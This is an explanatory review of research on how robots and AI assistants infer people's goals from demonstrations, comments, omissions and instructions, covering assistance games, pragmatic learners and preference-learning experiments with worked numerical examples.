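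A learner could try to estimate how strongly each person is trying to teach, as Ho and colleagues did when they fitted their model. But Ho and colleagues already knew which colours were safe. A learner that doesn't know this would have to infer both the person's goals and how strongly they are trying to teach from the same few moves. A detour over orange tiles could mean that the person is teaching or that they like orange.

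## The cooperative game between a person who teaches and a machine that learns

People in the teaching experiments taught because researchers asked them to, but someone who works with a robot has their own reason to teach it, since the robot can help more once it knows what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this incentive into a game between a human and a robot. Both earn the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Researchers also call such games assistance games.

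### Why teaching pays

The game begins with a random draw of a starting situation and a reward function. Both players know the odds of the draw and see the situation, but only the human sees the reward function. On each turn they act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward. Since both want the highest total reward, neither needs a separate incentive to teach or to learn. The human teaches when the reward gained from better help later exceeds the reward lost by teaching.

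Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching an expert who acts as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with it. First, a robot that watched somebody make coffee and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the cooperative game it tries to get coffee for the person. Second, the approach does not allow for teaching, in which the person might explain the steps or show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup.

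Their main example is a human who makes two office supplies and a robot that then makes many more. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It starts out knowing only that a paperclip is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that a staple is worth 1 minus that value. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51:

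| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert acting alone would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that staples are worth more, but not that the difference is tiny. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn but gain 4.1 on the robot's. The human's best strategy is to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot in this example would respond the same way whether or not it expected to be taught, so the whole gain comes from the human's choice.

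Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated map, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In their example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. The robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, even though it interpreted them as expert demonstrations.

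### Modelling a human who makes mistakes

The best pair of strategies assumes the players can agree on them before the human learns the reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might therefore be for the human to just transmit the reward function to the robot. For example, the human could tap it out in an agreed code. This would be valid, but it tells us little about how to interpret people who haven't agreed on a code.

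Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with one who makes Boltzmann-rational choices. They also assume that the human can estimate what the robot currently believes and sees its action before responding. Their solution uses a quantity called Q, the total reward the team can expect for a given goal, depending on the situation, the robot's belief and both players' current actions. It has four parts:

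1. The human tends to choose actions that are good for the team: P(human action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q).
2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule: new belief in a goal ∝ P(human action | goal) × old belief in that goal.
3. The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaging over the possible goals and the human's likely responses.
4. A Bellman equation, which relates the value of acting now to the value of what follows, connects the turns: Q = reward now + γ × expected Q on the next turn.

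The number γ (gamma) discounts later rewards. In the last equation, the next turn starts from the robot's updated belief, so Q includes the benefit of teaching. This makes the human pedagogic without the separate teaching bonus, κ, that Ho and colleagues used. The robot is pragmatic because the probabilities it uses to update its belief come from a human who takes that belief into account.

In most planning problems under uncertainty, we know in advance how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, so we can work out how beliefs will change before working out which actions are best. We can't do that here, because how the robot should interpret an action depends on when the human would choose it, which depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on how it interprets the action. The solution has to make all three consistent, and Fisac and colleagues find it by working backwards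 from the last turn. They call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

### When waiting means soup

Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. The cook and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The cook wants soup but can't say so, and the robot initially believes the cook wants salad.

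On the second turn, the cook waits, whether the robot is literal or pragmatic. A literal robot assumes that the cook acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. It learns too little from the pause, and the team fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the robot gives soup a probability of 0.3. The cook can add spinach, which leaves only salad possible, or wait and let the robot choose the meal. The right meal is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 5.

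The literal robot thinks a cook who wanted salad would be equally happy to add the spinach or leave it to the robot, and so would wait half the time. A cook who wanted soup would almost always wait. So when the cook waits, the robot raises its probability of soup to only 0.46 and makes salad.

For the pragmatic robot, there are two consistent solutions:

| Robot's response to waiting | Chance of waiting if the cook wants soup | Chance of waiting if the cook wants salad | Belief in soup after waiting |
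|---|---|---|---|
| Makes soup | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Makes salad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If waiting leads to soup, a cook who wants salad has to add the spinach, so waiting is evidence that the cook wants soup. If waiting leads to salad, the cook gets salad with or without adding the spinach, so waiting is not evidence of what the cook wants, and the robot has no reason to change its response. The team makes the right meal 99% of the time in the first solution and 70% in the second.

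In a larger version of ChefWorld, Fisac and colleagues gave the robot four equally likely recipes and calculated how often the team would succeed:

| Human's reliability | Literal robot, human who ignores its learning | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

All the humans were simulated. Each robot worked with the kind of human it expected, so the table doesn't show how well a robot does when it is wrong about the person. Teaching helps little when β is 1 because the human chooses too erratically for the robot to learn much from any choice.

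### Making larger games solvable

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, but each move in that problem includes a rule for what the human should do under every possible goal. If the human and the robot each have three actions and the goal is one of six recipes, there are 3⁶ possible rules for the human and three actions for the robot, or 2,187 combinations on every turn.

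Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search through these rules. Their method compares complete plans for the robot, each of which specifies how the robot will respond to every human action. Since the human knows the goal, the method can calculate the human's best action under each plan directly:

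value of a plan for a given goal = reward now + γ × highest expected value of the rest of the plan, over the human's possible actions

The planner now searches over only the robot's three actions on each turn. To allow for human mistakes, it replaces the highest value with an average weighted by how likely the human is to choose each action. This also deals with the circular reasoning, because the plan fixes the robot's responses before the planner predicts what the human will do. In the soup example, the planner would compare the plans in the table and choose the one that succeeds 99% of the time.

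The savings were large in a cooking game with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

For games with three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The researchers also adapted approximate methods, which handled games with up to seven ingredients. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states.

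The solutions included signals that would be pointless for somebody cooking alone. In one game, the human wanted either soup or a sandwich, and the recipes shared some ingredients. The human's best strategy was to prepare tomatoes if they wanted soup and do nothing if they wanted a sandwich, because preparing a shared ingredient might not have shown the robot which meal to make. With this strategy, the team always made the right meal, while literal pairs failed up to half the time in games with three ingredients.

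These results depend on the human acting as the model predicts. In further simulations with four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human sometimes made mistakes. When the human ignored the robot's learning, success fell to about 70% with a rational human and 40% with an erratic one.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. Ten participants preferred the pragmatic robot, but it was significantly more successful only in the hardest version of the game, which had five recipes. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. This suggests that people may teach without much prompting, but the researchers had told participants which robot would interpret their actions as teaching. Each game lasted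 only two turns, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

Better planning can't settle every choice between equilibria. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Swapping the colours would work as well as matching them, so the person and the robot need a convention. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever option stands out, and expect that robots will need to do the same.

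Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use literal behaviour as the natural starting point. They imagine a literal human, a literal robot that learns from that human, a pedagogic human who plans for that robot, and finally a pragmatic robot that learns from the pedagogic human.

In the simplified soup game, the literal robot gives soup a probability of 0.46 after the cook waits. If this robot also chooses its actions with a β of 5, it makes soup 40% of the time. A cook who wants salad now has a reason to add the spinach instead of risking soup, and a cook who wants soup has a reason to wait. When the pragmatic robot takes this into account, waiting raises its belief in soup to 0.76, so it makes soup, and the two players reach the better equilibrium after one round of reasoning.

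Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, with a perfectly rational human, one round leads to an optimal solution if every goal ends up with its own signals and using them doesn't reduce the team's reward. They also showed that a literal robot can remain wrong however rational it thinks the human is. If an action is the only good one for the true goal but one of two equally good ones for the alternative, an initial belief of b in the true goal can rise to at most 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one third, this limit is below one half.

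In their block-building example, this left the human unable to stop the robot from building the wrong shape. The human could correct the pragmatic robot from any starting belief. They argue that pragmatic robots therefore give people more control even if the model of the human is inaccurate, but their evidence comes from proofs and a small simulated game.

Their method wouldn't determine what the buttons mean. A literal human gains nothing from pressing either button, so the first round gives no reason to match the colours. The players would need an existing association or some experience with each other.

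In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human's preference can change each round, and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. Ten possible preferences and ten actions per player already give 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The researchers found the first efficient learning methods that provably earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, minus a shortfall that shrinks over time. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

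If the human and the assistant start with a shared code for translating sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. Without that code, it takes roughly 16 times as many. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too, which real users won't do.

### From recipes to houses and conversations

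The largest assistance games avoid the problem of finding an equilibrium by using a fixed model of the human. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the player can see the house plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard reinforcement-learning method built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the player's next action, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. Its model of the player combines planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced human helper.

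With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated player needed 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper only reduced the number to 241. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest, so it had learned something about the whole wall from a single correction.

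The fixed model of the person omits part of the original game, in which the person can find new ways to teach as the assistant improves. The assistant can still learn from whatever teaching the model reproduces. But real people may change their behaviour as they get to know an assistant, which would make its model of them out of date.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends assistance games to conversations, where goals are descriptions in ordinary language and earlier solution methods don't work. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and to score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then compares the expected value of acting now with the expected value of asking a question first, minus a penalty for asking. In the soup example, a robot that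 is 70% sure the user wants salad should ask if the answer would be clear and the penalty is less than 0.3.

The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for somebody with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, compared with about 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and the researchers haven't yet tested it with real users. Language models played the users in both tests, though in the question-answering test the researchers gave REVOIR a different user model from the one that generated the replies.

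## What comments mention and what they leave out

REVOIR asks people what they want, but people also comment on a robot's behaviour without being asked. Both what they say and what they choose to comment on are evidence of what they want. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that use both kinds of evidence.

The experiment used a game in which one player steers a robot around a screen to collect objects. The objects come in three colours and three shapes, which makes nine kinds. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, can see the values. After each round, the teacher types whatever comments they like.

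### From a comment to reward weights

The learner splits each comment into a sentiment and the features it concerns. The sentiment is a number for how positive or negative the words are. A word-scoring tool called VADER supplies a figure between −1 and 1, which the researchers multiply by 30. A feature is a property that may affect the reward, here a combination of colour and shape. Finding the features is harder, because it depends on the form of the comment:

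| Form | Example and sentiment | Features it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" (+17) | Everything the learner collected in that round |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" (+17) | The objects in that corner, which the learner could have collected |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" (−16) | Yellow objects in general |

The learner then works out which reward weights would explain the sentiment, using Bayesian linear regression:

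sentiment = average weight of the features concerned + random noise

A feature that came up twice counts twice in the average. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of only 1/2, so one comment can change the estimates a lot.

Suppose the learner collects two pink squares and a blue circle, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent". The learner's estimate rises to 19.7 for pink squares and 9.8 for blue circles. The teacher may have been pleased despite the blue circle, but the learner can't tell that from praise for the whole round. Descriptive comments avoid this problem because they name the feature the teacher has in mind.

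### What "pink circles" implies

Teachers often named an object without giving an opinion of it, as in "pink circles". VADER scores this comment as 0, and the literal learner treats that score as a measurement of what pink circles are worth. Its estimate stays at 0, but the standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. The learner would have done better to ignore the comment than to become almost certain that pink circles are worthless.

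The pragmatic learner has two extra rules, which the researchers based on Grice's maxims of quantity and relation:

1. If a comment has no sentiment, assume a sentiment of +15.
2. After each update, make a second one with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the comment didn't concern.

The comment "pink circles" now raises the estimate for pink circles to 14.7. The other eight estimates fall to −3.7 each if the −30 applies to their total, or to about −26 each if it applies to their average. Either way, the robot heads for the corner with the pink circles and leaves everything else. If the teacher's next comment is "blue squares", the estimate for blue squares rises above 14, and the estimate for pink circles barely falls because the learner's uncertainty about it is already low.

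The second rule is crude. In one of the game's reward functions, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. A teacher who types "pink squares" has named the best objects, but the learner will then avoid pink triangles, which are also worth having. The rule also applies to criticism, so "I think Yellow is bad" lowers the weights for pink and blue objects too, although a human listener would probably conclude that they are better than yellow ones.

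### People teaching the learners

In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each, one as teacher and the other as learner. Of these rounds, 63% included evaluative comments, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones. Teachers tended to describe the objects at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach one of three artificial learners. The third was a neural network that had learned to predict rewards from the comments in the first experiment. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds:

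| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human, from the first experiment | 44.3 |

After adjusting for differences between rounds and between teachers, Sumers and colleagues estimated the pragmatic learner's advantage over the literal one at 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The advantage is probably real, but it could be quite small. Unlike the artificial learners, the human learners also saw their score after each round, so their figure reflects more than their understanding of the comments.

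The two rules helped most with descriptive comments. When the learners received only descriptive comments and played 100 new levels after each one, the literal learner scored 40.6 and the pragmatic learner scored 58.2. But the researchers tested the rules only as a pair, so the gain may come more from treating neutral comments as praise than from penalising omissions. They also chose −30 by searching for a value that worked well in this game. A player has eight seconds and can reach only one corner, so a teacher has good reason to name only the best objects.

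### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

People also leave things out when they explain a choice. Standard preference training records only which of two options a person prefers. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask people which features determined their preference. They assume that the features a person doesn't mention made no difference, so the person would still prefer the same option if those features were swapped between the two.

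In their example, a person compares two mushrooms with features (0, 1) and (10, 2). The person prefers the first mushroom and says the reason is the first feature, which might be poison content. The learner then swaps the mushrooms' second features and adds a comparison to its training data in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1).

If the person leaves out k features, the learner can swap or keep each one, which gives 2^k combinations. One of these is the original pair, so a single answer yields up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons. If the person mentions two of six features, for example, the maximum is 15. The number is lower if the mushrooms share a value for any feature the person left out, because swapping it changes nothing.

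The algebra shows how much the learner is assuming. If the reward is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, the two comparisons require:

−10w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −10w₁ + w₂ > 0

Together these mean that −10w₁ is larger than the absolute value of w₂. The second feature may still matter, but too little to reverse this choice. However, the usual training method fits probabilities rather than strict inequalities. For these two comparisons the best fit is always w₂ = 0, because any other value makes one of the observed choices more probable and the other less probable.

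Peng and colleagues assumed that unmentioned features were irrelevant to the particular choice, and swapped only the values the person had seen. They also considered the less cautious assumption that these features were irrelevant in general, which would have let the learner try every possible value. But in a model with one weight per feature, even the cautious swap pulls that weight towards zero for every mushroom.

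In the full method, people also compare the options feature by feature. In simulations with six mushroom features, it needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward function, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The swaps and the feature-by-feature comparisons each helped on their own. The method also outperformed ordinary comparisons when tested on real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

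In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the full method again learned more accurate rewards. People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who also described the deciding features did not take significantly longer, even though they had more to do. The groups were too small to rule out that describing features takes extra effort.

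The researchers gave these participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Someone with a list of what matters is much less likely to forget something or struggle for words than someone describing what they want at home.

### Why a feature goes unmentioned

Both methods work well if people mention whatever matters to them. Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and its owner says only "Keep the mug upright." The robot starts with even odds that its distance from the laptop matters. If it does matter, the owner would have mentioned it with probability p, and if it doesn't, the owner would never have mentioned it. By Bayes' rule:

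P(laptop matters | not mentioned) = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Chance that the owner would mention it if it mattered | Belief that it matters after silence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |

A robot that treats silence as proof of indifference is assuming the first row. There are at least four reasons why the owner may not have mentioned the laptop, and they have different consequences:

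| Reason for the silence | What happens if the robot lowers the laptop's weight |
|---|---|
| The laptop doesn't matter | The robot is right, and learns faster |
| The owner takes it for granted | A robot that was keeping its distance starts to drift closer |
| The owner forgot it | The robot becomes confident when it should be unsure |
| The owner can't put it into words | The robot makes the same mistake, and asking for a fuller description may not help |

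The second case is awkward because people may be least likely to mention what they consider most obvious. Prior knowledge can help. If the robot starts out 95% sure that people want coffee kept away from laptops, and p is 0.1, silence lowers its confidence only to 94%.

Repeated silence can also mislead the robot. With a p of 0.5 and even prior odds, five comments that don't mention the laptop would reduce the robot's belief to 3% if each silence were independent evidence. But an owner who takes the laptop for granted will leave it out every time, so the silences after the first add no evidence. The rule of lowering weights after every comment doesn't account for this.

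### Leaving unmentioned features alone

A robot can instead treat silence as approval of what it is already doing. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who tells a car to slow down near schools and so implicitly accepts its route and position in the lane. The paper's system combines comments with physical corrections. When a driver steers away from traffic cones, the car's position in the lane also changes, so a system that learned only from the steering would conclude that the driver cared about both the cones and the lane position. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks the cones as relevant, and the system keeps the weights on other features close to their current values.

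Leaving aside what the language model suggests about the size of the change, the update is:

change in weight = α × (r + ε) × change in the feature

Here r is 1 if the comment concerns the feature and 0 if it doesn't, α sets the overall rate of learning, and ε is a small constant. If α is 1 and ε is 0.01, a correction that changes both features by one unit moves the cone weight by 1.01 and the lane weight by 0.01.

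In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, this rule cut the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.30. Adding the language model's estimate of how far each weight should move reduced the error to 0.08. In a simulated block-moving task, however, nearly all the improvement came from the estimate. When 15 non-experts taught driving, the full system also had a significantly lower error than one that learned from steering alone.

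The rule preserves mistakes as well as good behaviour. If the robot wrongly avoids a bowl and nobody ever mentions the bowl, it will keep avoiding it.

### Asking a language model what matters

Other systems use a language model's general knowledge to interpret what a comment leaves out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that is told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and edits its list of relevant features. It adds the laptop, extends the rule to all electronics, and removes the bowl. In a simulated test where the robot had to add one feature and remove another, this method scored 1.00 out of 1, while a method that could only add features scored 0.59.

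The language model can fill in what most people take for granted, like the fact that coffee damages electronics. The paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Its study of 12 users didn't test such cases, because the researchers assigned everyone conventional goals, such as keeping a candle away from paper.

A robot can also limit the damage when the language model is wrong. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to mark which parts of a scene an instruction made relevant. One version of their learner deleted everything else. Another kept all the information but incurred a penalty whenever a random change to an unmarked part altered its predicted reward:

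total loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when unmarked parts change

λ sets how heavily the learner is penalized for using the unmarked parts. The learner can still use one of them if the demonstrations clearly show that it matters. When the language model's marks contained errors, the version that deleted information did badly, especially with more demonstrations. The version with the penalty still did better than a learner without marks.

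Hwang and colleagues also studied instructions with a word missing, such as "Stay away". Their system compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path and uses a language model to suggest which object would explain the detour. The suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time. In these cases the person relied on the demonstration to identify the object, rather than forgetting it or taking it for granted.

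### Asking the person

None of these methods can tell whether a person has forgotten something. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain in *Robots That Know What to Ask* why this is so hard to tell from demonstrations. In their model, a feature's effect on a person's behaviour depends on how much it matters multiplied by how much attention the person pays to it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect, so the behaviour looks the same whether the feature doesn't matter or the person isn't paying attention to it.

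The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. If someone always keeps the same distance from the laptop, they are probably controlling that distance. If the distance varies, they may not care about it or may not have been paying attention. The robot uses a language model to exclude features that are unlikely to matter to anyone, names those it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations.

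In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot requested demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot perform the task. The effects were small, but the difference was significant. The researchers had reminded everyone of all four goals beforehand, so knowing the goals was not enough for people to teach them well.

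Because new demonstrations take effort, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead asks people to choose between two movements. Before asking, it keeps its estimates for features the person taught well, discards those for features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its questions then focus on the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions, compared with a robot that kept all its original estimates.

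In a second study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on each improved learning significantly. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. In the simulations, when the person had neglected only one feature, the benefit of the explanation faded after the first few questions, because answers about that feature alone couldn't show how to balance it against the others.

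Both papers start from demonstrations. A robot could apply the same three treatments to features that a comment leaves out, but it would need another way to detect neglect, because a single comment has no variation to measure.

Asking also depends on people knowing what they want. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between homes or films with nine listed attributes, then rate how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that such correlations typically ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 in earlier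 research.

Morris and colleagues listed every attribute, so their results show that people can often judge how important something is once somebody names it, but not that they would have mentioned it themselves. A robot that is unsure about the laptop should therefore ask about it specifically, not just whether it has missed anything. If its owner can't explain what they want, the robot could show two routes that differ only in how close they pass to the laptop and ask which is better.

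## How far an instruction should generalise

A learner that knows what a comment refers to still has to decide how long the comment applies. When a traveller tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight," the assistant knows which flight to book today. The traveller may also like the airline and want it again next month, or may have said "JetBlue" only because it was the quickest way to name the flight that leaves at the right time.

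### Picking a flight and describing a taste

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, assume that people choose their words for two purposes, to get the right action now and to describe what they like:

P(words | reward function, options) = α × P_action(words | reward function, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | reward function)

P_action describes a speaker who cares only about today's flight and favours words that would lead an instruction-following system to pick the best flight on the list. P_reward describes a speaker who states their preferences regardless of which flights are on the list. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how nearsighted the speaker is. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function, as in the Rational Speech Acts model.

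Suppose the flight the traveller wants is the only JetBlue flight on the list and also the most expensive. The learner starts with even odds that the traveller loves JetBlue or loves expensive flights. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" pick it out equally well, so P_action is 0.5 for either phrase under both hypotheses. When describing their taste, a JetBlue lover says "JetBlue" with probability 0.9, and a lover of expensive flights says it with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented.

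| α | Chance of "JetBlue" from a JetBlue lover | Chance of "JetBlue" from a lover of expensive flights | Belief in a lasting taste for JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The value of α affects what the assistant does at the next booking, when the choice is between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta one. In the game that Lin and colleagues used to test their model, an assistant earned 25 points for booking the right flight and lost 100 for a wrong one and 20 for asking. If asking always led to the right flight, the assistant should book without asking only when it is more than 84% sure which flight is right. It would book JetBlue if α were 0 but ask if α were 0.5.

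If the traveller answers "the JetBlue one" again, even a learner with an α of 1 can be certain, because someone who prefers expensive flights would have wanted Delta. A learner that considers only today's choice can therefore still discover lasting preferences, but only after a choice that distinguishes between the hypotheses.

### What people wrote to a booking assistant

In the game, called FlightPref, one player had secret preferences over eight flight features and another acted as the assistant. Each game had up to six rounds of three flights, and the preferences stayed the same throughout. The dataset contains 813 games and 2,568 messages.

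Lin and colleagues then had artificial learners read the messages and choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

| Learner | Correct choices in new sets |
|---|---|
| Considers only the flight the words pick out (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Considers only what the words say about preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Considers both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
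| Uses whichever of the first two does better in each round | 62.9% |

The combined learner did about as well as a learner that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest, which would score 60.2%. Its lead over the second learner is statistically significant but small. The test also used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which people had communicated best.

Language helped most in the early rounds, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first. Later they often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight still gave some information about all eight features. The learner's instruction-following part correctly identified which flight a message meant only 74% of the time, which limited the learner's performance. When the researchers skipped the messages the learner had misunderstood, the combined learner's lead over the second learner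 after six messages grew from about 2 percentage points to 6.

The last row of the table shows that a single α doesn't suit every message, though it isn't a usable method because it picks the better learner with hindsight. Some players wrote just enough to identify a flight, such as "the cheaper the better". Others wrote with later rounds in mind, as in "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" Players had a reason to think ahead, because they earned more if the assistant could manage later rounds alone. Someone booking one flight has less reason to, so a learner that assumes people write as these players did might read too much into an ordinary request.

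### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues replace α with a quantity that has a more direct meaning. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions that the speaker expects the words to guide, including the present one. A helpful speaker chooses words to maximise the listener's average reward over all of them:

value of the words = (1/H) × reward in the present situation + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future situations

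When H is 1, only the present counts. As H grows, the value approaches the average over every situation the listener might meet.

In the paper's example, a guide helps tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom," or a description, such as "Green is +2." A literal tourist who gets an instruction takes that mushroom if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A literal tourist who gets a description believes it, assumes that the other features are worth nothing on average, and tends to pick the mushroom with the highest expected reward.

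Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a solid blue one worth −2, and every later patch has three mushrooms drawn at random. With the paper's settings for the tourist, the average reward per patch works out as follows:

| The guide's words | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
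| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch but worth only 0.25 in later ones, because two patches in three don't contain a spotted red mushroom. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but worth 1.28 in each later patch, so it becomes the best thing to say when there are four patches to visit.

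Simulated guides also favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were several. The advantage of instructions at short horizons grows with the number of mushrooms in the patch, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom, which a description often can't do.

### Inferring the horizon from the wording

The wording itself is a clue to the horizon, since people who are thinking about one decision tend to instruct and people who are thinking about many tend to describe. Sumers and colleagues' learner therefore infers the horizon and the reward function together:

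P(reward function | words, situation) ∝ P(reward function) × sum over H of [P(H) × P(words | reward function, situation, H)]

For each possible reward function, the learner calculates how likely a speaker would be to choose these words at each horizon, then averages over the horizons.

In the flight example, suppose a traveller thinking about one trip gives an instruction 80% of the time and a description 20% of the time, and a traveller thinking about many trips does the reverse. The two kinds of traveller are equally common. A learner told that only today's trip matters to the traveller would assign a probability of 0.5 to a lasting taste for JetBlue, and one told that future trips matter would assign 0.9.

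- After "Book the JetBlue flight," there is an 80% chance that the traveller means only this trip, so the belief is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.
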